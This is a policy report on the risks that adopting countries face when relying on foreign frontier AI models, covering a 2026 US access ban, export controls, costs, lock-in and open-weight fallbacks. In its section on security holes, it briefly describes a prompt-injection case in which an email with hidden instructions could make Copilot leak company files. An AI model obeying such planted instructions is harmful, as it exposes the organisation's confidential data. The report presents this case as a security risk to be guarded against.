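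Singapore reacted most calmly. An MP asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier models and how far behind the frontier it could acceptably fall. The digital development ministry replied on 7 July that frontier models help with specific tasks such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these tasks make up a small part of the demand for AI, and that capable models were already available for most uses (MDDI, 2026). It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and planned to use several providers. The ministry did not say how large a lag would be acceptable, which is the part of the question that will matter most if restrictions return.

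### How much the June ban shows

The ban probably did little direct harm. Suppose an office worker saves 4% of their time with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Over the ban's 12 working days, or 96 hours, that worker would lose about an hour, plus the time it took to switch models. Without any AI models for a year, the same worker would lose around 85 hours. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a ban on one new model is a poor test of what a general cut-off would do.

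Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk", the danger that important services all depend on one provider. The comparison was premature in June, because hardly anything important could have come to depend on a three-day-old model. It would be much more accurate if a government withdrew a model that banks, tax offices and hospitals had used for two years.

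The legal argument for this power is not limited to new models. If answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, the US government could apply the same reasoning to Opus 4.8 or to an American company's ordinary cloud software, as Mayer Brown warns. A data centre in Britain would not have preserved access, since the directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

The United States has strong reasons to use this power sparingly. Its AI companies need foreign customers to pay for their enormous investments, and every ban makes Chinese and domestic alternatives more attractive to those customers. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The quarrel was also unusual because the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the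 military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Some observers saw the directive as further punishment. A supplier on better terms with its government may be a safer choice, although the request to OpenAI suggests that good relations don't protect customers completely.

The balance could change as models improve. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) expects restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up, because future models could have far greater military and hacking abilities than Mythos. The United States would then have the most reason to withhold the best models when their advantage over other models was largest and losing them would do other countries the most harm. The June ban did little harm, but that is weak evidence about how much harm a later ban would do.

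Delays like the one for GPT-5.6 may be more common than withdrawals, and they cost less. Getting every technology a month late would cost less than 0.2% of income, at Comin and Mestieri's rate of about 2% for each year of delay. AI is improving much faster than railways or telephones did, so a month's delay may matter more, especially to people defending computer networks against attackers who don't have to wait.

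American policy is also hard to predict. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden administration rule controlling exports of model weights, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later the department imposed controls on access to a model, which goes further than controlling exports of weights. A country planning its AI use over ten years has to allow for several more reversals.

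### Controls on chips and on Chinese technology

Two measures from the autumn of 2026 affect adopting countries less directly. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

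| Measure | Dates | Whom it reaches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12–30 June 2026 | All foreign nationals, including those in the United States | Anthropic's other models |
| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | 26 June–9 July 2026 | Everyone except about 20 approved companies at first | OpenAI's earlier models |
| China's draft export controls | Proposed 16 October 2026 | Chinese exporters of the listed technologies, and foreigners who want a restricted model deployed in their own country | Use through websites, apps and APIs; technology already public through open-source releases or papers |
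| US rule on remote access to chips | From 19 November 2026 | Data centres with significant Chinese customers, and through them Chinese developers | Data centres without such customers |

The American chip rule closes a gap that had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A data-centre company in Malaysia, for example, might have to choose between Chinese customers and easier access to chips. The rule doesn't stop a New Zealand firm from renting computing power or using a model.

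The rule would affect most adopting countries through the quality of Chinese models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Countries that count on free Chinese models as a backup would then have older models to fall back on, and American companies would face less price competition. Congress was considering even stricter chip controls in early December.

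China's draft takes almost the opposite approach to the June directive. The United States restricted the use of a model that never left American computers, while China would control transfers of the technology but not remote use. A British company could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an app, but the developer would need permission to deploy it in a British data centre. Without that permission, the company would depend on a hosted service.

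The exemptions protect open-weight models that are already public, so Kimi K3 would stay available. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, which would still let Beijing hold back the next Kimi before anyone abroad could download it. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

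## What else does a country risk by relying on foreign models and adopting quickly?

A country that never loses access to foreign AI still has to pay for it, on terms it doesn't set. Adopting quickly adds separate risks, because an institution can come to depend on a system before anyone has found its faults.

### Payments that go abroad

Trade statistics rarely separate AI from other software, so estimates of what countries pay foreign technology companies cover much more than AI. The figure most often quoted in Europe comes from Asterès' *La dépendance technologique aux services de cloud et logiciels américains* (2025), which relied on interviews because trade data on the subject are poor. The European Parliament's *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025) converts that figure into a share of GDP. The table adds figures for Japan from *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty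 Concerns*, for Thailand from the news site bangkokbiznews (2026), and for New Zealand from *Big Tech Little Tax* (2026), a report by the campaign group Tax Justice Aotearoa that draws on company accounts.

| Economy | Yearly payments | Share of GDP | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €264 billion | 1.5% | Companies' purchases of American cloud services and software |
| Japan | Over ¥10 trillion | About 1.5% | All foreign digital services, including advertising and music |
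| Thailand | About 105 billion baht | About 0.6% | Foreign online services, averaged over four years |
| New Zealand | NZ$2.8 billion | About 0.6% | Payments by three American companies' local arms to their own groups |

The New Zealand total, about NZ$530 per person, combines 2025 accounting-year figures for the local companies of Microsoft (NZ$1,290 million), Google (NZ$1,166 million) and Amazon Web Services (NZ$353 million). Much of Google's figure is advertising revenue, which has little to do with AI. But the total leaves out subscriptions that New Zealanders buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

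The bill for AI alone would be smaller. If half of New Zealand's 2.9 million workers had a subscription at NZ$35 a month, the total would be about NZ$610 million a year, or 0.14% of GDP. Each subscription would cost NZ$420 a year, roughly ten hours' pay at the average wage. The 3% time saving that Danish chatbot users reported would be about 50 hours a year, so the country would gain much more than it spent if workers put the saved time to useful work. The bill would grow much larger if firms began paying for AI agents to do whole jobs, as *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns* predicts.

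Owning the model would keep some of this money at home. *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic told a business partner its gross margin on existing models was about 75%, so only about a quarter of the price covers the cost of running them. A New Zealand developer with an equally good model and the same margin could keep in the country up to NZ$460 million of the NZ$610 million, or about US$270 million a year. Leicht's project would cost more than 400 times as much.

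A country that builds frontier models also has to import the hardware. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links record American goods imports of $365 billion in October 2026 to the push for AI. Researchers at the Minneapolis Fed estimated that the American goods deficit in 2025 would have been about $200 billion smaller without the AI boom (reported in *AI 투자 늘수록 무역적자 확대*, 정승필, 2026). The New York Fed found no material effect on the current account, a broader measure that also includes services and investment income (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Fed says AI boom has yet to widen US current account deficit*). But the United States sells AI services worldwide, while a country new to building models would import chips years before it had anything to export.

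Governments also lose tax revenue. Google's New Zealand company passes about 92% of its revenue to a sister company in Singapore and pays around NZ$6 million a year in income tax. Tax Justice Aotearoa argues that some of Microsoft's payments are really royalties, which New Zealand could tax at 5% or more. A 5% tax on all NZ$1,290 million would raise about NZ$64 million. Using existing tax rules might avoid American retaliation (RNZ, 2025). The risk of retaliation has already made governments cautious. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and New Zealand had withdrawn its own bill the month before (International Trade Administration, *New Zealand Country Commercial Guide*).

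### Price rises and retired models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Customers' bills don't fall that fast, because customers move to better models and give them more work. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices by type of model and found that they halved about every 13 months for the cheapest models and about every 19 months for mid-range ones, but showed no clear decline for flagship models.

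Customers have trouble avoiding a price rise when vendors add AI to software they already use. In a survey of 54 European IT chiefs, the cost of cloud services and software had risen by 8.7% a year for three years, and by up to 51% at contract renewal, according to CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026). They expected rises of about 12% a year for the next five years, or 76% in total. The study lists bundled AI as the second cause of the increases, and half the IT chiefs could not measure its benefits (ActuIA's *Cigref*). The sample is small, and Cigref, which commissioned the study, represents large companies with an interest in lower prices.

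Microsoft's consumer plans are the best-documented example. After the company added its Copilot assistant, a British personal plan cost £84.99 a year, while a version without Copilot cost £59.99. Britain and Australia have both acted without needing a model of their own. Britain's competition regulator is investigating whether Microsoft made the cheaper plan too hard to find (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). Australia's regulator has taken Microsoft to court on behalf of about 2.7 million customers (ACCC, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*).

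Large buyers can face sudden price increases too. Anthropic ends a customer's discount, typically about 15%, as soon as the customer reaches the limit in its contract, Parekh writes. Every further token then costs about 18% more (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). In April 2026, Anthropic also stopped covering use through OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, under its flat-rate subscriptions and began charging those users by the token (Tangermann, 2026, in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). Competition limits how far providers can raise prices. OpenAI responded with cheaper models, and some companies have moved towards Chinese models because of rising fees, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026).

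Suppliers also retire old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, restored it for paying users after complaints, and retired it for good in February 2026. Business customers usually get more notice, at least 60 days in Anthropic's case. That is enough for a marketing firm, but not for a hospital that spent a year testing a model on its own patients' records and would have to test the replacement before relying on it. A national developer could keep an old model running for as long as its customers wanted, though taxpayers might have to cover the cost.

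### The cost of changing supplier

Lock-in can happen "through stealth" as proprietary connections, data formats and specialised skills accumulate over the years, according to Chatham House. Suppose a New Zealand insurer pays NZ$1 million a year for AI, and changing supplier would cost NZ$300,000 in rewritten instructions, tests and training. Over a three-year contract, its supplier could charge up to 10% more than an equally good rival before switching would save the insurer money.

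Models seem fairly easy to swap. CodeRabbit, a code-review company that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as its main supplier within six months. Cloud providers are much harder to replace. In July 2025 Britain's competition regulator found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year. The danger for an adopting country is that AI suppliers also become harder to replace, as agents gain access to a firm's files and learn its procedures.

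Switching can still be affordable for a government that depends on a foreign supplier. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's office software on about 30,000 government computers. It expected to spend €9 million on the change in 2026 and save €15 million in licence fees, though these are the state's own figures and the work began years earlier. A domestic AI supplier could lock in its customers just as easily as a foreign one, but the profits would stay in the country.

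### Foreign law and small languages

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data even if it stores the data in Europe. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never hand over French public data this way without France's consent. He added that it had not happened so far.

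A private lawsuit has had wider effects on AI users than any known CLOUD Act order. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order affected people around the world who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations lasted until September. New Zealand's privacy rules would not have prevented this. They restrict disclosing personal data overseas, but according to the International Trade Administration, sending it to a cloud provider or foreign data processor doesn't count as disclosure.

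Building a model would solve this problem only if a domestic company also ran it. If a French model runs on Amazon's computers in Paris, an American court could still order Amazon to hand over the data. Imported chips matter less here, because Nvidia doesn't receive the data that its customers process.

Poor support for a country's language is a better argument for building, and it is cheap to act on. Models learn less about a language with little written text. In MMLU-ProX, a 2025 test that put the same questions to 36 models in up to 29 languages, the gap between languages reached about 24%. Using a model in a small language can also cost more, because models split unfamiliar words into more tokens and providers charge for each one. Foreign developers reduce these gaps when they have a reason to. With GPT-4o, OpenAI cut the number of tokens in a sample of Telugu text to less than a third,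 but Telugu has more than 80 million native speakers. Māori has far fewer, so its speakers have less reason to expect the same attention.

Te Hiku Media built a system that transcribes Māori speech without needing a frontier model. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech for it in ten days, and its reported accuracy is 92%. Japan is also investing in models for its own language, for use in government services, while buying frontier models from American companies, according to Chatham House.

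### Little say over how models behave

Foreign developers decide what an adopting country's models refuse, which sources they treat as reliable and when they are safe to release. Chatham House warns that countries closely aligned with one superpower may have to accept its standards and values. Chinese models provide some evidence of this. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre works for a rival government, but outside researchers have found similar censorship.

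The largest test so far of countries' influence over a foreign AI company came in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. ChannelLife New Zealand reported that campaigners told New Zealand it could no longer rely on technology companies' goodwill. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the feature. None of these three countries had built a comparable model, so their leverage came from their laws and their willingness to block the service.

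A government that relies on foreign models has less influence over how they are tested before release. Developers share unreleased models with a few government institutes, mainly in Britain and the United States, and most adopting countries have no such arrangement. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* describes a hypothetical city that buys foreign policing software and can't find out how often it flags innocent people, because the code is a trade secret. A real buyer who signed such a contract would have the same problem. A country with its own model could inspect all the training data and choose the tests. It still couldn't predict everything the model would do, since even the leading developers can't.

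### Mistakes, outages and security holes

In October 2025, the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. The police had supported the decision with intelligence about trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which never took place. West Midlands Police's chief constable first told MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that the invented match came from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired within days. The police had made other errors in the case, so Copilot wasn't the only cause.

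Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a 2025 report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and it refunded the last instalment of its fee. Simple checks would have caught the errors in both countries, but the text looked finished and nobody checked it. A home-grown model wouldn't prevent such errors, and would probably make more of them if it were weaker.

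It is less clear how often such errors get through. A study by 22 public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of about 3,000 answers AI assistants gave to news questions in mid-2025. Newer models are more accurate, but that could make staff less careful, since people rarely keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

When many institutions use one provider, a failure there also affects all of them at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted Britain's tax authority and several British banks. Four weeks later, a fault at Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects web traffic, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. A firm that had paid for both so that one could back up the other could have lost both. In the UAE, two-thirds of the businesses that pay for AI use only one tool, IT Business Net reports, and AI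 already makes up about a quarter of their software spending. If they depended on a single national model instead, they would be just as exposed to outages, and a small developer might take longer to fix them.

Connecting AI to company data gives attackers new ways in. Researchers showed in June 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a company's files without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack. Two months later, attackers stole access keys belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, and used them to copy customer records from more than 700 organisations, including several security companies. The attackers exploited the broad access that customers had given the tool, and did not need to fool the AI.

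Hasty adopters seem to skip basic precautions. In IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, 13% reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could use these systems. IBM sells such controls. The survey also doesn't give the share of organisations without a breach that lacked them, so it can't show how much the controls would have helped.

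### Fewer jobs for beginners

Junior accountants and programmers do many of the tasks that AI does best. A firm that stops hiring them saves money now, but in ten years it will need experienced staff that other firms have trained. If most firms do this, a country that adopted AI quickly could run short of people able to check the AI's work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall. A King's College London study found that the British firms most exposed to AI had cut junior positions by about 5.8% and total staff by 4.5%.

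Both studies compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so their results may partly reflect other changes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. Humlum and Vestergaard measured actual chatbot use in Denmark and found no effect on hours or pay by the end of 2024. The evidence is strong enough to justify watching entry-level hiring, but not to forecast how many jobs a fast adopter would lose. Building a frontier model would do little to replace any lost jobs, since Leicht's $500 billion project would employ only about 3,200 people, most of them specialists.

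### What slow adoption costs

Supporters of fast adoption answer that waiting is also risky. *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns* says that fewer than half of Japanese businesses are actively bringing generative AI into their operations, well below the American and German shares, and that such delays are eroding the country's competitiveness. It urges firms to adopt AI even if the digital deficit grows. The argument is reasonable, but the article doesn't measure the loss from waiting. The best available guide is the 4% productivity gain that the Bank for International Settlements paper found among European adopters. A firm that waited a year might forgo a gain of about that size that year, but it could also learn from other firms' mistakes and buy a better model for less.

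There is better evidence on the risk of unsanctioned use, meaning staff using AI tools their employer hasn't approved. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 survey, nearly half of the employees who used AI at work said they had put company information into public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or passed its work off as their own. One in five organisations in IBM's survey traced a breach to unsanctioned AI, and those with a lot of it had breach costs that were about $670,000 higher on average. Delaying adoption therefore doesn't keep AI out of a workplace. An approved tool with proper data protection should be safer, though neither survey tested whether providing one reduces unsanctioned use.

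Delay also keeps old computer systems in use. More than two-thirds of New Zealand's government systems run on outdated technology that may be open to attack, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking the productivity dividend of digital government for New Zealand* (2025). Tom McMahon of Mandala Partners, who wrote the report, estimated that moving to cloud services faster would save NZ$360 million a year until 2035, or 14% of the government's IT costs (CFOtech New Zealand). Microsoft would earn much of the money spent on the move, and the estimate concerns cloud services rather than AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre addressed AI more directly in May 2025, forecasting a growing divide by 2027 between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and those that don't. The forecast fits how security companies used Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

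### Whether safeguards speed adoption

Some adopting governments say they don't have to choose between speed and safety, because people use AI more when they trust it. Singapore offers companies AI Verify, a set of tests for their AI systems. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) presents it as part of Singapore's effort to shape international rules. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that high-value sectors won't use AI at scale until they have control over it and confidence in its reliability, so strong data protection could speed up adoption. They don't test this argument.

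Surveys only partly support this claim. In a 2025 poll for the Tony Blair Institute, 38% of British adults named lack of trust as a barrier to using generative AI, making it the most commonly named barrier. But only 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who had never used it. Using AI may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be more willing to try it. If use does build trust, free access could build more trust than a new regulator would.

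Changes over time are harder to reconcile with the idea that adoption needs trust. In 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62% by early 2025, and fewer people thought it trustworthy. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI doubled, from 34% to 71%. New Zealanders were the least likely of the 47 nationalities to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, yet New Zealand ranks seventh in Microsoft's estimates of AI use.

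People who distrust a chatbot can still use it and check what it writes, but they have less control when a tax office or hospital uses AI on them. They may respond by withholding their data, as more than a million NHS patients did in 2021. Safeguards are therefore more likely to speed adoption in public services than in private offices. A government could test this by introducing the same AI service in several regions, providing an independent audit and a right to human review in only some of them, and comparing how many people opt out.

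## How can an adopting country reduce its dependence?

An adopting country can prepare substitutes for the models it might lose, or it can give foreign companies and governments reasons not to cut it off. Leicht told Reed that any strategy short of building a frontier model is a bet, for example that cheap alternatives will stay close behind the best models. But these strategies cost far less than building a frontier model, and a country can pursue several at once.

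### Keeping an open-weight model at home

A ministry that wanted a fallback would first copy the weights from Hugging Face, an American site that hosts models, to its own disks. It would then load them onto servers with enough memory and start a serving program such as vLLM, free software that passes requests from many users to the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the commands for this. The service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so an application that already uses that format needs little more than a new address. Most of the effort goes into buying the servers, connecting the model safely to the ministry's records, and checking that the model's answers are good enough.

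Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Compression can make a model slightly less accurate, so the ministry would have to test the version it planned to run.

Large companies already work this way. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and its assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A benefits office would need more careful checks, since a wrong answer there can leave someone unable to pay their rent.

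How much a country loses by switching to an open model depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

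Other estimates of the gap are longer. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave an average of four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

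The average also obscures large differences between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports that it scored 39.4% against Claude's 65.8% on very hard exam questions without tools, and 31.5% against 65.0% on rebuilding whole programs. The change might make little difference to a tax office that uses AI to sort letters, but a research institute could lose most of the capability it was paying for.

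Cybersecurity is a weak spot for open models, which trailed by six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing attacks fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The change makes the model a little less useful both to criminals and to people who look for flaws to fix them.

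### Whether a Chinese model is a safe fallback

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so a country that keeps one in case of an American ban still depends on China for the next version. In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees also found that the United States had no competitive open alternative at that price.

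The two Republican chairs compared the trend to the spread of the Chinese company Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing. They warned that a model's behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. They added that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Removing Chinese models later would take years, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

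The Huawei comparison only partly fits a downloaded model. A phone network needs parts and updates from its supplier, whereas a ministry can run a model without an internet connection and replace it by pointing its applications to another model. An isolated model can't send records to China, but it could still slant its answers or write insecure code, so someone has to test for both. The chairs are right that a model is harder to replace once companies have customised it and built it into other products.

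Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) made the opposite case two months earlier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that people who own their model can use it without anyone's permission. It reports that open models do as well as closed ones on tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and the chairs want American models to win. An American win matters much less to New Zealand, which would be importing models either way.

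Amazon released Ergo's weights eleven days after the House report came out. A country can now keep an American open model if it accepts about three more months of lag, and storing both models costs almost nothing. Congress may encourage more such releases. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models.

No country can be sure that open models will stay this close. The House report attributes much of China's apparent progress to copying the outputs of American models. If that is correct, American companies could widen the gap by getting better at preventing such copying. A stored copy of an open model would keep working, but each month it would fall further behind the models other countries were using.

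### The cost of getting through a three-month cut-off

Suppose a country of five million people loses access to all foreign-hosted models for three months and wants to keep its essential public services running with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table shows an estimate of how many chips it would need. The figures for use and efficiency are guesses, and readers with better ones can substitute them.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
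|---|---|---|
| Use by staff | 100,000 people in health, benefits, tax and emergency services, 40 requests a day each | 4 million requests |
| Use by the public | 100,000 enquiries a day, 10 requests each | 1 million requests |
| Length | The model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per request | 25 billion read and 5 billion written a day |
| Busiest hour | 15% of the day's requests | 1.04 million read and 208,000 written a second |
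| Work per token | Two operations for each of the 104 billion parameters the model uses at a time | 208 billion operations |
| Speed of one chip | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 10% efficiency when reading and 2.5% when writing | 2,160 tokens read or 540 written a second |
| Chips for the busiest hour | 482 for reading and 386 for writing | 868 chips |
| Spares | A quarter more, in servers of eight | 1,088 chips |

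Generating text is less efficient because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Eight of Nvidia's recent chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, have 2.3 terabytes in total, which is enough for the compressed weights and the conversations in progress.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | $100,000 per chip, spread over four years | 27.2 |
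| Electricity | 1.8 kilowatts per chip all year, at $100 a megawatt-hour | 1.7 |
| Engineers | 40 people at $200,000 each | 8.0 |
| Tests and rehearsals | A fixed allowance | 5.0 |
| Total | | 41.9 |

The cost and power per chip are Leicht's totals for the $500 billion project divided by its three million chips. The fallback would cost about $42 million a year, or roughly $8 per resident. The country would have to pay every year, even though the cut-off lasts only three months, because it couldn't buy and install a thousand chips in the week after a ban.

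Until the fallback is needed, the servers could do routine work. At Moonshot's list price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the same traffic would cost $100,000 a day, or $25 million over 250 working days. If the government used its own servers instead, the net cost of the fallback would fall to about $17 million a year. Staff would also know the model before they had to rely on it.

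The main reason to pay for a fallback is that some services might stop altogether without AI, for instance if a benefits agency had replaced most of its telephone staff with it. A fallback is therefore worth more the more deeply a country adopts AI. Saved working time is a weaker reason. If AI saves the 100,000 staff 4% of their hours and an hour is worth $25, losing it for three months would cost about $52 million. A fallback costing $17 million a year would pay for itself on those savings only if such a cut-off happened about one year in three.

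Deeper adoption also makes the fallback more expensive. AI agents read and write far more text than a person asking questions. If they raised traffic tenfold, the country would need almost 11,000 chips and about $300 million a year, or $60 per resident. It could reduce the number of chips by giving emergency services priority, or by using Ergo, which uses about half as many parameters at a time as Kimi.

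The country would have to own the servers or rent them from a local company. American companies run much of the world's cloud, and although the June directive didn't stop foreigners from renting computing power, a wider order might. If the United States also stopped selling chips, the existing ones would go on working, so a country with a stock of spare parts could manage a cutoff of three months, but not one of several years.

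### Contracts with several providers

An organisation can send every request from its applications through a small program, often called a gateway, which forwards it to whichever model the organisation has chosen. The organisation can then switch suppliers by changing one setting instead of rewriting dozens of programs. It also needs a set of real tasks with known good answers, so that it can tell within hours whether a substitute works.

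Chatham House recommends that governments require compatible systems in their contracts, set money aside for emergencies and agree terms with alternative suppliers in advance. Agreeing early matters because a ban would send thousands of customers to the remaining suppliers in the same week, and customers without reserved capacity might have to wait.

Using a second supplier continuously adds little to fees. If a customer with a 15% discount sends a tenth of its requests to another company at full price, its bill rises by about 1.8%. Engineers' time costs more, because they have to maintain and test two versions of the instructions, since each model responds differently to the same ones.

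Japan comes closest to this approach among the larger countries, combining American models with its own. Chatham House thinks the approach suits Japan and Singapore because they have the expertise to manage several systems. It also warns that buying from American, Chinese and European companies at once may make all three sides suspicious, particularly in defence.

Contracts with two suppliers offer little protection if both suppliers answer to the same government. Within two weeks in June 2026, American officials restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer that used one company to back up the other could have lost the best model from each. A sound backup would be a model from a European or Canadian company, or an open-weight model run within the country. Either would probably be weaker than the model it replaced.

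### Data centres in return for access

Forethought, a British research organisation, suggests that countries host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. Power and building sites are scarce, so the companies have a reason to agree. Forethought adds that data centres abroad would give a company more leverage in disputes with its own government.

The UAE has gone furthest. It is the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate programme and has committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House. In return, it gained better access to American chips and models. Few countries could offer as much. By Leicht's figures, a one-gigawatt site like Stargate UAE would hold about 545,000 chips and cost around $50 billion. The frontier company might pay for the chips, but running the site around the clock would use about a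 fifth of New Zealand's electricity output.

A company's guarantee would almost certainly not protect a customer from an American export order, because a contract can't release an American company from American law. The June directive made no exception for the UAE. A customer might win compensation if its contract provided for it, but wouldn't get the model back.

An agreement between governments would be stronger. It could require months of notice before a suspension, or exempt hospitals and other named services. But a later administration could abandon it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which summarises a workshop held five days after the June directive, reports that many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It argues that without trust, such promises matter less than what each side could do to the other.

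A host country might do better to negotiate for access to the chips. The fallback above needs 1,088 of them, about 0.2% of the chips at a one-gigawatt site. Giving the government priority access to that many in an emergency would be a very small concession for the company, and the government could run an open-weight model on them even if the hosted model became unavailable. American export licences for the chips could forbid this, so the host would have to resolve the issue before construction began.

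### Leverage over what the frontier needs

Some countries make things that American AI companies can't easily replace. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy argues that supplying such things is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if the best models pull far ahead and the United States restricts access to them.

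This leverage works slowly. The US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreigners, but if the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they already had. The shortage would take many months to reach AI companies. The threat could deter a long ban, but it couldn't restore a hospital's service within a week. The Netherlands would also struggle to carry out the threat, because ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including a light source developed in San Diego.

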